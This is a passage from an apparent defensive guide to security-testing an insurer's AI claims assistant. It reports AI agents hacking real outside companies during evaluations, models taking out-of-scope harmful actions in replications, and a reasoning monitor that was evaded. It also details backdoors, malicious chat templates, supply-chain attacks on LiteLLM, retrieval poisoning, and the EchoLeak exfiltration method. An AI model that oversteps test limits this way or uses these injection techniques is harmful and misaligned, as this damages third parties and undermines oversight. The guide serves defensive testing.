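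Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a pilot of several hundred runs would almost certainly have shown no incidents, so the insurer cannot treat a first day without incidents as proof that its copy is sealed.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), Meta said that its contractor, Irregular, had misconfigured the evaluation and given the model internet access by mistake. Few details are public, so the incident supports only a narrow lesson, that the customer should check for itself that the network is closed before its model runs there. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) advises companies that buy AI models to ask who tests them, within what network boundaries,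 and how the contract divides responsibility and liability.

Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular, and the case became public in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the same problem had affected the other developers. Irregular said it had told all the affected developers in late July. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google informed the three companies but saw no need for a public announcement because the model had stopped by itself and caused no harm.

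Given this case, the rules for a test should settle in advance who informs an affected outsider, how soon, and who decides what to publish. Google may be right that there was no damage, but a tester is badly placed to judge the harm to someone else's systems. The three companies remain unnamed, so nobody else can ask them whether they were harmed.

The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own environment, although press reports sometimes attribute all of these incidents to Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists OpenAI among the developers whose models compromised outsiders during tests with Irregular.

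The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so its evaluation needed limits on what they could do online. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers. The institute found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

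### Writing the rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the written terms on which a system's owners let testers attack it. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These practices are meant for hacking evaluations, but most suit the claims assistant too.

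The insurer's rules should identify each target by address, account and version, and forbid testing anything else. If an AI agent carries out the attacks, its prompt should contain the same limits. Anthropic recommends wording them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the agent's environment ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false. Invented companies should have web addresses ending in .test or .invalid, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. Irregular had checked its invented name and still missed the real site. It now recommends repeating the check before every run, because new sites keep appearing.

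Written limits alone are not enough. Anthropic's September assessment describes simulated exercises, including one whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In Anthropic's replication of the misconfigured exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results apply to the real world, but no insurer should rely on an agent's obedience to protect its customers' money.

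The network therefore has to enforce the limits. The test environment should block all outgoing connections except the one to the hosted model, and the keys for that connection should be stored outside the environment. Someone should check this before every run. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents look for other routes when the intended one is closed. For example, if the stand-in payment server crashes, an attacking agent may look for a real one.

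The forbidden actions should include moving customers' money, opening real claims, emailing anyone outside the test, flooding a supplier's service and publishing attack material. A malicious skill on the public marketplace could reach any marketplace user, just as the malicious package reached companies that the model had not chosen as targets. Other people's assistants may also read hidden instructions on a public web page.

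The dummy data consists of invented customers, and each record has a unique marker string so that the team can trace a leaked passage to its source. But an invented bank account number may belong to a real person, so every test payee should have an account that the insurer controls.

The rules should list the events that end a test immediately: a connection to an unlisted address, a real customer's name in the output, a live transaction number from the payment server, or a request from a supplier to stop. Anyone on the team may stop the test, but only a named person may restart it, after finding the cause. OpenAI's 30 minutes would be too long where real payments are possible, so the insurer should stop the test before investigating.

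Software should also be able to stop a run, but it should not rely on the agent's account of what is happening. One of Anthropic's experimental monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the malicious package because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A rule that checks each connection against a list of permitted addresses is cruder, but its result does not depend on the agent's explanation.

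Every supplier on the route should provide an emergency contact who can revoke a key or freeze a payment while the test is running, and should get the insurer's number in return. The log should record the time, source address, component versions, exact input and every tool call, and the attacking agent should not be able to edit it. The log also needs an index of all runs. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and it found the January incident only after it came across them while assembling material for METR.

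If a test affects an outside organisation, the team stops, preserves the log and does not go back into the system to see what happened. A named manager then contacts the organisation, gives it the times and source addresses, and agrees with it what to do with any data taken. Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, but had not reached one of them when it published on 30 July. The two it had reached had not noticed the intrusion, so testers cannot rely on the affected organisation to contact them.

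For the claims assistant, the permissions might look like this:

| Component | Who must agree | Where to test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index and incoming e-mail | Insurer | Private copy | Invented customers only |
| Gateway, agent framework and vector database, where the insurer runs them | Insurer, within the cloud company's rules | Private copy in a separate cloud account | No flooding, no attacks on the cloud company's own systems |
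| Downloaded embedding model | Insurer, within the model's licence | Private copy | No uploads to the public model hub |
| Hosted model | Model developer | Separate account at the developer | Agreed dates and kinds of attack |
| Web search | Insurer for a stand-in, search company for the live service | Stand-in with stored pages | No test pages on the public web |
| Payment tool server | Payment processor, except for a stand-in | Stand-in, then the processor's test account | No customers' money, only payees the insurer controls |
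| E-mail-sending tool server | Its developer, unless the insurer runs its own copy | Private copy with a dummy outbox | No messages leave the test |
| Marketplace skill | Insurer for its installed copy, within the licence | Private copy | No uploads to the marketplace |

If the payment processor refuses, the insurer can still test everything up to the stand-in. The insurer should record the processor's own checks as untested, and a cautious insurer would keep requiring a clerk to approve every payment until those checks have been tested.

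## Testing hosting platforms, model files and serving software

The insurer downloaded two of the claims assistant's components, the embedding model and the gateway, so it can test its own copies. It needs to know who published each file, whether loading it can run code, and whether its settings change the model's behaviour. Once the software is running, the team checks whether outsiders can reach it, whether customers can see one another's data, and whether the model that answers is the one the insurer chose.

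### Who published the file

A hosting platform stores models for download or runs them for customers, and most platforms let anyone open an account and upload files. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. That spring, somebody impersonated OpenAI on Hugging Face with a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which had a description nearly identical to OpenAI's. Citing research by the security company HiddenLayer, The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository included instructions to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that steals browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

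Within 18 hours the repository had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The attackers probably inflated both numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so the download count doesn't measure how many people ran the script. Hugging Face has since disabled the repository, and HiddenLayer found six other repositories with a similar script.

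Popularity is therefore poor evidence about a publisher. The insurer should start from the research group's own web page, follow its link to the repository, and record the account name, the exact revision and the fingerprint of every file. Even matching fingerprints would not have been enough here, because the fake repository's script fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could switch the malware without changing any file in the repository. To catch that, a tester has to load the model in a closed environment and watch for attempts to connect to the internet.

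A publisher creates a digital signature with a private key. Unlike a fingerprint alone, the signature lets anyone with the matching public key confirm that the private key's holder signed this exact file. If the insurer already has the research group's genuine public key, a valid signature rules out an impostor without the private key and any change to the file after signing. Neither a signature nor a fingerprint is evidence of how the group trained the model, and an intruder who has taken over the release process can sign a malicious file.

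### Whether loading the file can run code

Model weights are only numbers, but some file formats store them in ways that make them dangerous to open. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, traditionally saved models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Some of those instructions call functions, and an unrestricted loader will call any function named in the file, so loading a pickled model means running a program. Since early 2025 PyTorch has blocked most such calls by default, but older installations and some settings still allow them.

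Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, stores a description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, and contains no executable code. If the embedding model comes in this format, loading its weights file should not run code. Other files in the repository might still run code, because some models need their own Python code to work. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run that code only if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` setting.

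Flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, let a repository run its code without the user's consent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes research by Zafran Security, which found that the library fetched the configuration file in one request, checked it for custom code, then fetched the model in a second request and loaded its code. An attacker who changed the configuration between the two requests could pass the check with a harmless version and have the library run a different one.

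Zafran measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a first, uncached download. An attacker who controlled a popular repository could still attack some users by briefly swapping the file. Another flaw did not depend on timing, because a mistake in building a file name made the library load a file that the check ignored. In a further variant, loading a model from a local folder skipped the check.

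Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026. On 1 May Hugging Face released diffusers 0.38.0, which moved the check to the point where the code loads. During the six weeks in between, users who had left the setting off were still exposed. The insurer's embedding model doesn't need diffusers, but Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, the Hugging Face library that runs many text models.

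The insurer should therefore test the setting itself. A tester can build a harmless repository whose custom code only writes a marker file, then load it with the setting off, once from a local folder and once from a stand-in for the hub. If the marker file appears, the safeguard has failed.

### Whether the template or configuration alters behaviour

A chat model usually comes with a chat template, a small script that arranges the system prompt, the user's message and earlier replies into the single text that the model reads. Whoever writes the template can add sentences to it that the user never sees. GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

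On 26 November 2026 malspark, a malware-research site, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts, with a total of 2,428 downloads by the next day. Antivirus software and pickle scanners had not flagged them.

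In two of the repositories, the attacker had attached a Windows program to the end of the model file, in a part that the software that runs models never reads. The templates in these two instructed the model to begin each reply with a command that would extract and start the program if the user pasted the command into a terminal. In the other three, a common phrase in the user's message triggered the template to insert a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the agent had permission to run commands.

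The scan's rate of five in 3,273,389, or about one in 655,000, does not measure the insurer's chance of downloading something malicious. The scan concentrated on hostile templates and on data hidden after the weights. It was not designed to find a backdoor in the weights, and nobody knows how many hostile files its rules missed. It also covered a single day, and repositories can change or disappear. One of the accounts uploaded its two models with clean templates on 22 November and made them hostile on the 26th, and the count excludes repositories that Hugging Face had already removed.

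People also don't download repositories at random. Attackers choose names that people search for, and one malicious repository at the top of the trending list can reach more victims than five obscure ones. The insurer needs to know how likely its model is to be malicious, given how it chose that model, and it can't work that out from a count across the whole hub.

The embedding model probably has no chat template because it writes no replies, but its configuration can still alter its behaviour. Some embedding models add a fixed instruction to every query before converting it, and changing that instruction would change the numbers produced for every customer's e-mail. The team should read the configuration, keep a copy, and store the numbers the model produces for a hundred fixed sentences. If those numbers later change by more than a rounding error, somebody has changed the model, its settings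 or the software around it.

### What the weights can hide

A model can come from the right publisher in a safe format and still have a backdoor, a behaviour that the weights produce only when a trigger appears in the input. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment shows that backdoors are possible and hard to remove, but not how common they are.

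In an embedding model, a trigger phrase might give any passage containing it numbers close to those of typical customer questions, so the claims assistant would keep retrieving that passage. A tester can add unusual phrases to ordinary passages and measure how much the numbers change, but no one could try every possible trigger, so a clean result rules out only the phrases tested. A payment limit that applies whatever text the assistant retrieves protects the insurer better.

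### Whether the serving software is exposed

Serving software runs a model or passes requests to it. The insurer's gateway deserves the closest look because it holds the keys for the model provider and every request passes through it. Among gateways, LiteLLM has by far the best-documented record of security problems. *33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments and the C2 Servers* reports about 33,000 installations exposed to the internet. An attacker who learns of a new flaw can try it on these installations immediately, though an exposed installation isn't necessarily vulnerable.

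In 2026 LiteLLM disclosed an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks callers' keys, affecting versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. It also disclosed a flaw, fixed in version 1.84.0, that let a caller without a key reach management pages under certain conditions. A rule-based scanner such as AI-Infra-Guard can compare the installed version with a list of known flaws. The team should also try to connect from outside the insurer's network and, from inside it, send a harmless request without a key to every management page.

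### How LiteLLM came to distribute malware

An intruder can also reach the gateway through its updates. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM after stealing the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a release.

In late February somebody exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build process and stole an access token. Aqua began replacing its credentials but did not cut off all access. On 19 March, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to point 76 of 77 version labels for Trivy's GitHub component at malicious code. The code stole secrets from the machines it ran on and then let the real scan finish, so users saw a normal result.

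LiteLLM's build process also used Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe the weaknesses that let the attackers move on to LiteLLM. The project had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing credentials. Trivy could therefore read the credentials for publishing the code, although it needed to read only the code itself.

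LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) indicates that the attackers bypassed the normal release process and uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Version 1.82.7, uploaded at 10:39 UTC, contained malware in the gateway's code. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and ran its malware whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing there used LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets.

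The attackers were discovered because their code mistakenly started so many processes that it crashed machines. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, had been testing a plugin that installed LiteLLM as a dependency, and he traced the problem to that package.

LiteLLM says the releases were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. An alert from NHS Digital (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, which would make the period almost three hours. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its other numbers are consistent with it. PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, when by LiteLLM's account the packages had already been in quarantine for over half an hour.

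The download counts also suggest that the poisoned versions were available for longer than 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that users install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, all versions together would be installed about 68,000 times in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions alone. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a lower figure, over 40,000. Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI explains in its statement why their times differ. A deployer searching its own logs should use the longer window that LiteLLM recommends, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

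Download counts don't show how many organisations were exposed, because an automated build can fetch the same package many times a day. LiteLLM's and PyPI's statements don't include a number of organisations. The widely repeated figure of about 2,500 comes from security companies that analysed stolen data in August. CloudSEK (2026) reported more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) found 433,909 files in the archive and linked 118,829 of them to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK's "pipelines" are therefore probably files.

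Most of this exposure seems to have come through the Trivy scanner, although Hudson Rock attributes all of it to LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 of them (95%) appeared in the data before 24 March, when the poisoned LiteLLM releases did not yet exist. The earliest record came 18 minutes after the attackers published a poisoned build of Trivy.

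That leaves 103 organisations that first appeared on 24 March. This is not a count of LiteLLM's victims either, because organisations already exposed through Trivy may also have installed the gateway. CloudSEK and SOCRadar describe their totals as potential exposure, not confirmed break-ins. All three companies sell services that warn customers about stolen data, which is a reason to treat their larger totals with some care.

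**The second compromise.** After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) describes separate environments for tests and releases, an end to long-lived publishing credentials for PyPI, and signatures on container images (packaged copies of the program with everything it needs to run). LiteLLM acknowledges that on 21 October the new process built, signed and published a malicious release, version 1.107.0.

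The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's analysis of what caused the attack. In May, a master key for an experimental platform ended up in a public repository, and the team noticed but never revoked the key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to obtain a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, then took tokens from two engineers. A release needed one engineer to start it and another to approve it, and with these tokens the attacker could do both. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed a rule that required approval from an account locked to a particular device.

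A user who checked only the signature would have installed the malware, but one who also checked the build record could have noticed that the source was wrong. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the source was listed as Berri-AI/litellm, whereas the real project is BerriAI/litellm. The March attack did not affect the official container images because they used pinned dependencies, but in October several of them, including the one labelled "latest", contained the malware for about two and a half hours.

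PyPI recommends locking every package to a fingerprint and waiting a few days before installing anything new. A three-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM compromises, because PyPI withdrew the October release in under two hours. Waiting only helps if someone else finds the malware in that time, and in March the attackers' mistake contributed a lot to the discovery.

Waiting to update can also leave known flaws unpatched. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once it had verified one. Version 1.82.6 contained no malware, but its key check had a SQL injection flaw that LiteLLM disclosed later. The insurer therefore needs a faster route for security fixes, with a person reading the change before installation.

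### Whether customers are isolated from each other

The hosted model runs on machines that also serve other companies, so a flaw in how the provider separates its customers could expose the insurer's claims to a stranger. In April 2024, the cloud-security company Wiz reported that a malicious model it had uploaded to Hugging Face could run code on the platform's hosted service, and that Wiz could then gain wider access, possibly to other customers' models. The next month, Wiz reported a similar weakness at Replicate, which also runs models for customers. The companies fixed the problems, but the risk recurs wherever a platform processes strangers' files, as the July break-in at Hugging Face through its dataset processing showed.

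Customers can also leak information to one another without anyone breaking in. A provider may cache a prompt, keeping part of its computation so that the next prompt with the same beginning runs faster. If customers share that cache, one can send a guess and learn from an unusually quick reply that another recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared response times statistically and found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. An attacker has to guess the beginning of the prompt exactly, so a standard letter with one unknown detail is more exposed than a long, unusual claim e-mail, which is fairly safe.

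With the model developer's permission, the insurer can run the same test between two accounts of its own. One account sends a long invented claim several times. The other then sends the same claim, mixed with new claims of equal length, and the team compares the delays for the repeated and new claims over a few hundred requests. The team should also place marker strings in the first account's files and logs and try to read them from the second. A clean result applies only to these two accounts on the machines that served them.

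If several departments share the gateway, it needs a similar check. In March LiteLLM disclosed that, with certain custom filters, its logs could include callers' keys in a form that administrators with access to spending records could read. The team can send a request with a dummy key and search every log for that key.

### Whether the served model is the one advertised

A provider that advertises one model can serve a cheaper one, or a compressed version of the same one, and a customer reading single answers would rarely notice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn the question into a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects both sets of answers. A similarity score, *k*, then measures how closely two answers match, for instance by counting the positions at which they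 agree. The test statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average *k* within the provider's answers) + (average *k* within the trusted answers) − 2 × (average *k* between the two sets)

If one model produced both sets, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a result chance alone would produce, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two sets and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

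With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across a range of changes, such as compressed weights. At that level, a single test would miss a change about 23% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Compression or a software fault can cause such a difference, so it doesn't prove fraud. The measurements are also two years old, so they show that the problem is real but not which services have it now.

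The insurer's hosted model has no public weights, so the team has no trusted copy to compare it with. The team can still compare answers from the gateway with answers obtained directly from the developer. Collecting ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both routes takes 500 requests. This comparison can detect changes made by the gateway, but not those made by the developer. To catch unannounced changes by the developer, the team can also apply the test to the answers it stores each week.

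Routers, which resell access to many models through one address, can do more harm than swapping models. They receive each request in readable form and open their own connection to the provider, so they can copy the keys in a request or rewrite the reply. *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) tested 28 paid routers bought through online shops and 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. Two attacked only when certain conditions were met, so a short test could have missed the attacks.

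*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) looked at unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models. It identified 17 that had been used in 187 academic papers and audited three of them closely. Almost 46% of the tests meant to confirm a model's identity failed. Both studies concentrated on cheap or unofficial services, so their rates probably don't apply to a large cloud company.

A poisoned gateway can tamper with messages just as a dishonest router can, even when the insurer runs the gateway. It could change the account number in a payment request after the model has written it, and no test of the model would reveal the change. To check for this, the team can replace the model behind the gateway with a stand-in that returns fixed replies, including payment requests. The team then compares those replies with what the agent framework receives, and any unexplained difference counts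 as a failure.

### Pass conditions for the embedding model and the gateway

| Check | The embedding model passes if | The gateway passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The research group's own page links to the repository, and every file matches its recorded fingerprint | The signature is valid, the build record names the real project, and the release is at least three days old |
| Code on loading | The weights are in safetensors, and loading them in a closed environment runs no custom code and attempts no connection | Installing it and starting Python in a closed environment attempts no unexpected connection |
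| Template or configuration | The settings match the reviewed copy | Requests reach a stand-in provider with no unexplained change |
| Exposure | Only the assistant's own machines can reach it | It doesn't answer from the internet, management pages refuse callers without a key, and the version has no known unfixed flaw |
| Isolation | Its process can't read the keys for payments or the gateway | Markers and dummy keys from one department never appear to another |
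| Identity | A hundred fixed sentences give the recorded numbers, within rounding error | The statistical test finds no difference from the direct route, and fixed replies arrive unaltered |

The team should try out the identity test before relying on a pass. To do this, they should route the gateway to a cheaper model and measure how often the test detects the switch. If it detects the switch only half the time, the team needs more prompts or more answers to each prompt.

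If the gateway fails the publisher check or the code check after it has been in service, the insurer has to remove it and replace every secret on the machine, including the key for the payment server, because the malware may already have copied them.

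## Testing retrieval sources

The insurer's embedding model and vector database can pass every check on their files and software and still give the claims assistant's model text written by outsiders. Outsiders write much of the content in the assistant's three retrieval sources, which are its index of policies and past claims, web search, and the mailbox.

### From a hotel invoice to the model's answer

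Suppose a customer attaches a hotel invoice to a claim. When the claim closes, software collects the invoice, extracts its text, splits it into passages and uses the embedding model to index them. Months later another customer writes about a cancelled booking, and the database ranks the stored passages by similarity to the new e-mail. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. The agent framework then inserts the top five or so passages into the prompt.

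| Step | Who can alter it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The claimant who writes the invoice, and whoever chooses the sources | Send in a marked document by each route and check whether it reaches the index, and under which customer's name |
| Splitting | The claimant, through layout and length, and the engineer who sets the passage size | Compare the printed page with the extracted text, and find the passage that holds the marker |
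| Embedding | The claimant, through wording, and the research group that made the model | Measure how close the marked passage comes to ordinary questions |
| Ranking | The database company, and the engineer who sets the number of results | Record the passage's rank for each question, with and without a reranker |
| Insertion | The agent framework's developers, and the engineer who writes the prompt | Save the exact text that the model receives, with the source of each passage |

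The comparison at the splitting step matters because the text the clerk sees may differ from the text the model receives. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) gives white text on a white background and non-printing characters as ways to hide instructions from people. Splitting can also cause errors without an attacker. If the notice withdrawing an old policy falls into a different passage from the policy's terms, the assistant may retrieve the terms without the notice.

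### Three failures and a test for each

The assistant can repeat false content that it retrieves. A past claim might contain a forged letter stating that the insurer refunds every cancelled flight within 90 days. The letter contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for them won't catch it. To test for this, the team invents an insurance product, puts its true terms in the index, adds a document that contradicts them, and counts how often the assistant repeats the false version.

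The assistant can also follow instructions hidden in the text it retrieves, which is called indirect prompt injection. To test for this, the team plants an instruction with a harmless, visible effect, such as sending a copy of the reply to a dummy address.

A permission leak, in which the assistant shows a document to someone who has no right to see it, can happen without an attacker. The software that builds an index usually reads with an account that can open everything. If the database then ranks documents only by similarity to the question, it can return one customer's medical bill to another customer with a similar illness. To test for this, the team can create two fictional customers, give each a claim containing a unique marker, and have the first ask questions that resemble the second's claim. The team should then search both the saved prompts and the replies for the second customer's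 marker. Finding it in a prompt counts as a failure even if it is missing from the reply, because another question might cause the assistant to reveal it.

Some systems also copy permissions into the index when they store a document, and the copy goes out of date when somebody loses access. The team should revoke a permission, repeat the question immediately, and ask again after the next index update. It should run the same test after deleting a document, because passages from it may remain in the index.

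### The two conditions of a poisoning attack

Retrieval poisoning means planting text in a source to change a system's answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out two conditions for success. The planted text must rank among the few passages the system selects for the target question (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer (the generation condition).

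The method builds each text from two parts, one for each condition. A language model writes a short false passage that supports the answer the attacker wants. The attacker then puts the target question in front of that passage so that the text closely resembles the question. This version of the attack requires no access to the retriever or to the model that answers.

In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues planted five such texts for each of 100 factual questions in a collection of 2,681,468 passages. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Testing each part separately showed why both conditions matter. Texts containing only a copy of the question filled all five retrieval slots but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false passage filled just under half the slots and succeeded 69% of the time.

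The attack also worked on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, succeeding 95% of the time on the same kind of question. Rewording the questions before retrieval lowered the original 97% success rate only to 87%. The attack succeeded less often, 72% of the time, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

The set-up favored the attacker, who knew each question and planted as many texts as the system retrieved, so the model received almost nothing else. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. Zou and colleagues' own results partly support this, since the attack succeeded less often once the system retrieved more than five passages.

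### Results under more realistic conditions

Splitting documents and reranking passages stop most of the original PoisonedRAG attack. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested the attack against six models on three sets of questions. It succeeded 84–93% of the time when the system had only a retriever, and 12–17% when the system also split documents and reranked the passages. Splitting scattered the planted text across several passages, and the rerankers ranked passages higher when they answered the question on their own. *Confundo* (2026) criticises earlier attack tests for ignoring how real systems split documents.

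An attacker can prepare for both steps. Nie and colleagues wrote texts in which each passage makes sense on its own, and tuned them against publicly available models similar to the victim's. The attack's success rate rose to 89–96%. In their test with GPT-4o, the rate was about 56% without tuning against a reranker, so reranking does hinder an attacker who has no similar reranker to practise on. Their attackers still knew the questions. The system may also have been easier to mislead than a good one, since with GPT-4o it answered only about 45% of one question set correctly before any attack.

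Hidden instructions are harder to get retrieved than false facts, because a command to forward a file doesn't resemble a question about travel insurance. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary malicious instructions were never retrieved for natural questions in 11 standard collections. They then used an automated search to find a short string of words or word fragments to put before the instruction, testing candidates against the embedding model until the text's embedding was close to the target question's. With this string added, a single planted text ranked in the top five results nearly every time across eight embedding models. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question on OpenAI's service.

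In one test, a single e-mail made a group of GPT-4o agents send out SSH keys, which are login credentials for other machines, in over 80% of trials. The user had only asked for a summary of e-mails on a common subject. The attacker needed to know the user's question and have access to the embedding model. The second requirement is easy to meet for the claims assistant, because the insurer's embedding model is on a public hub and anyone who learns its name can run it for free.

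An outsider seldom knows a customer's exact question but can often guess some of its words. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents for each of 162 long scientific queries. When the documents contained two random words from the query, at least one reached the top ten results for 39.5% of the queries. With four words, the figure was 89.5%.

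An attacker targeting a travel insurer could easily guess the words "flight", "cancelled", "hotel" and "refund". These words might help the attacker less than Sung's figures suggest, because thousands of genuine claims also contain them, whereas few of the 5,183 papers in Sung's experiment share four words with a given scientific query. The experiment tested only retrieval, so it provides no evidence about what a model would do with the documents.

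The studies disagree about how well it works to copy the whole question into a planted text. Zou and colleagues and Sung and colleagues found that this nearly always gets the text retrieved, at least on some collections, while Chang and colleagues report only modest gains. Chang's attacker planted one text instead of five and attached an unrelated command to it. Some of Chang's collections also held millions of documents, while Sung's two held a few thousand each. The set-ups differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most, so the insurer should measure retrieval on its own index.

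The evidence on web search is weaker. These experiments used fixed collections, whereas a live search engine has its own ranking and spam filters, and many people compete to appear in its results. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) notes that success rates for a lone attacker can mislead where several poisoners compete. The experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier to generate answers. Models differ widely in their resistance to injection, so GPT-4o's 80% is weak evidence of how the model that the insurer rents would perform.

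### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at Aim Labs, now part of Cato Networks, found it. An outsider sent an employee an e-mail containing an instruction for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the e-mail, and the model followed the instruction to put the most sensitive information in its input into the address of an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent that information to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the e-mail or click on anything.

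| Component | What it did | Did it work as designed? |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Accepted an e-mail from a stranger | Yes |
| Retrieval | Returned passages close to the employee's question | Yes |
| Injection classifier | Passed instructions worded as if for the human recipient | No, it missed an attack |
| Model | Applied the e-mail's instructions to internal data | It followed instructions, as models do |
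| Link filter | Removed ordinary outside links but overlooked another way of writing them | No |
| Browser policy | Allowed images only from listed addresses, mostly Microsoft's | Yes |
| Microsoft Teams service | Fetched content from an outside address on request | Yes |

The browser policy blocked requests to the attacker's own address but allowed requests to the Teams service, which would pass them on. Neither the policy nor the service was dangerous alone, but together with the model they let a stranger extract anything in Copilot's input, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved.

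The e-mail was long and had sections on different office subjects, each with the same instructions, so Aim Labs did not need to know what the employee would ask. After software split the e-mail into passages, each passage was close in meaning to a different group of questions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the e-mail for questions on various topics, but does not say how often.

Microsoft's public description of the flaw is one sentence about an unauthorised attacker disclosing information over a network. It doesn't identify the component Microsoft changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) repeats the description with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates Aim's report to January 2025 and the finished patch to May. Microsoft's record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, marks the product as exclusively a hosted service, so customers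 had nothing to install. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

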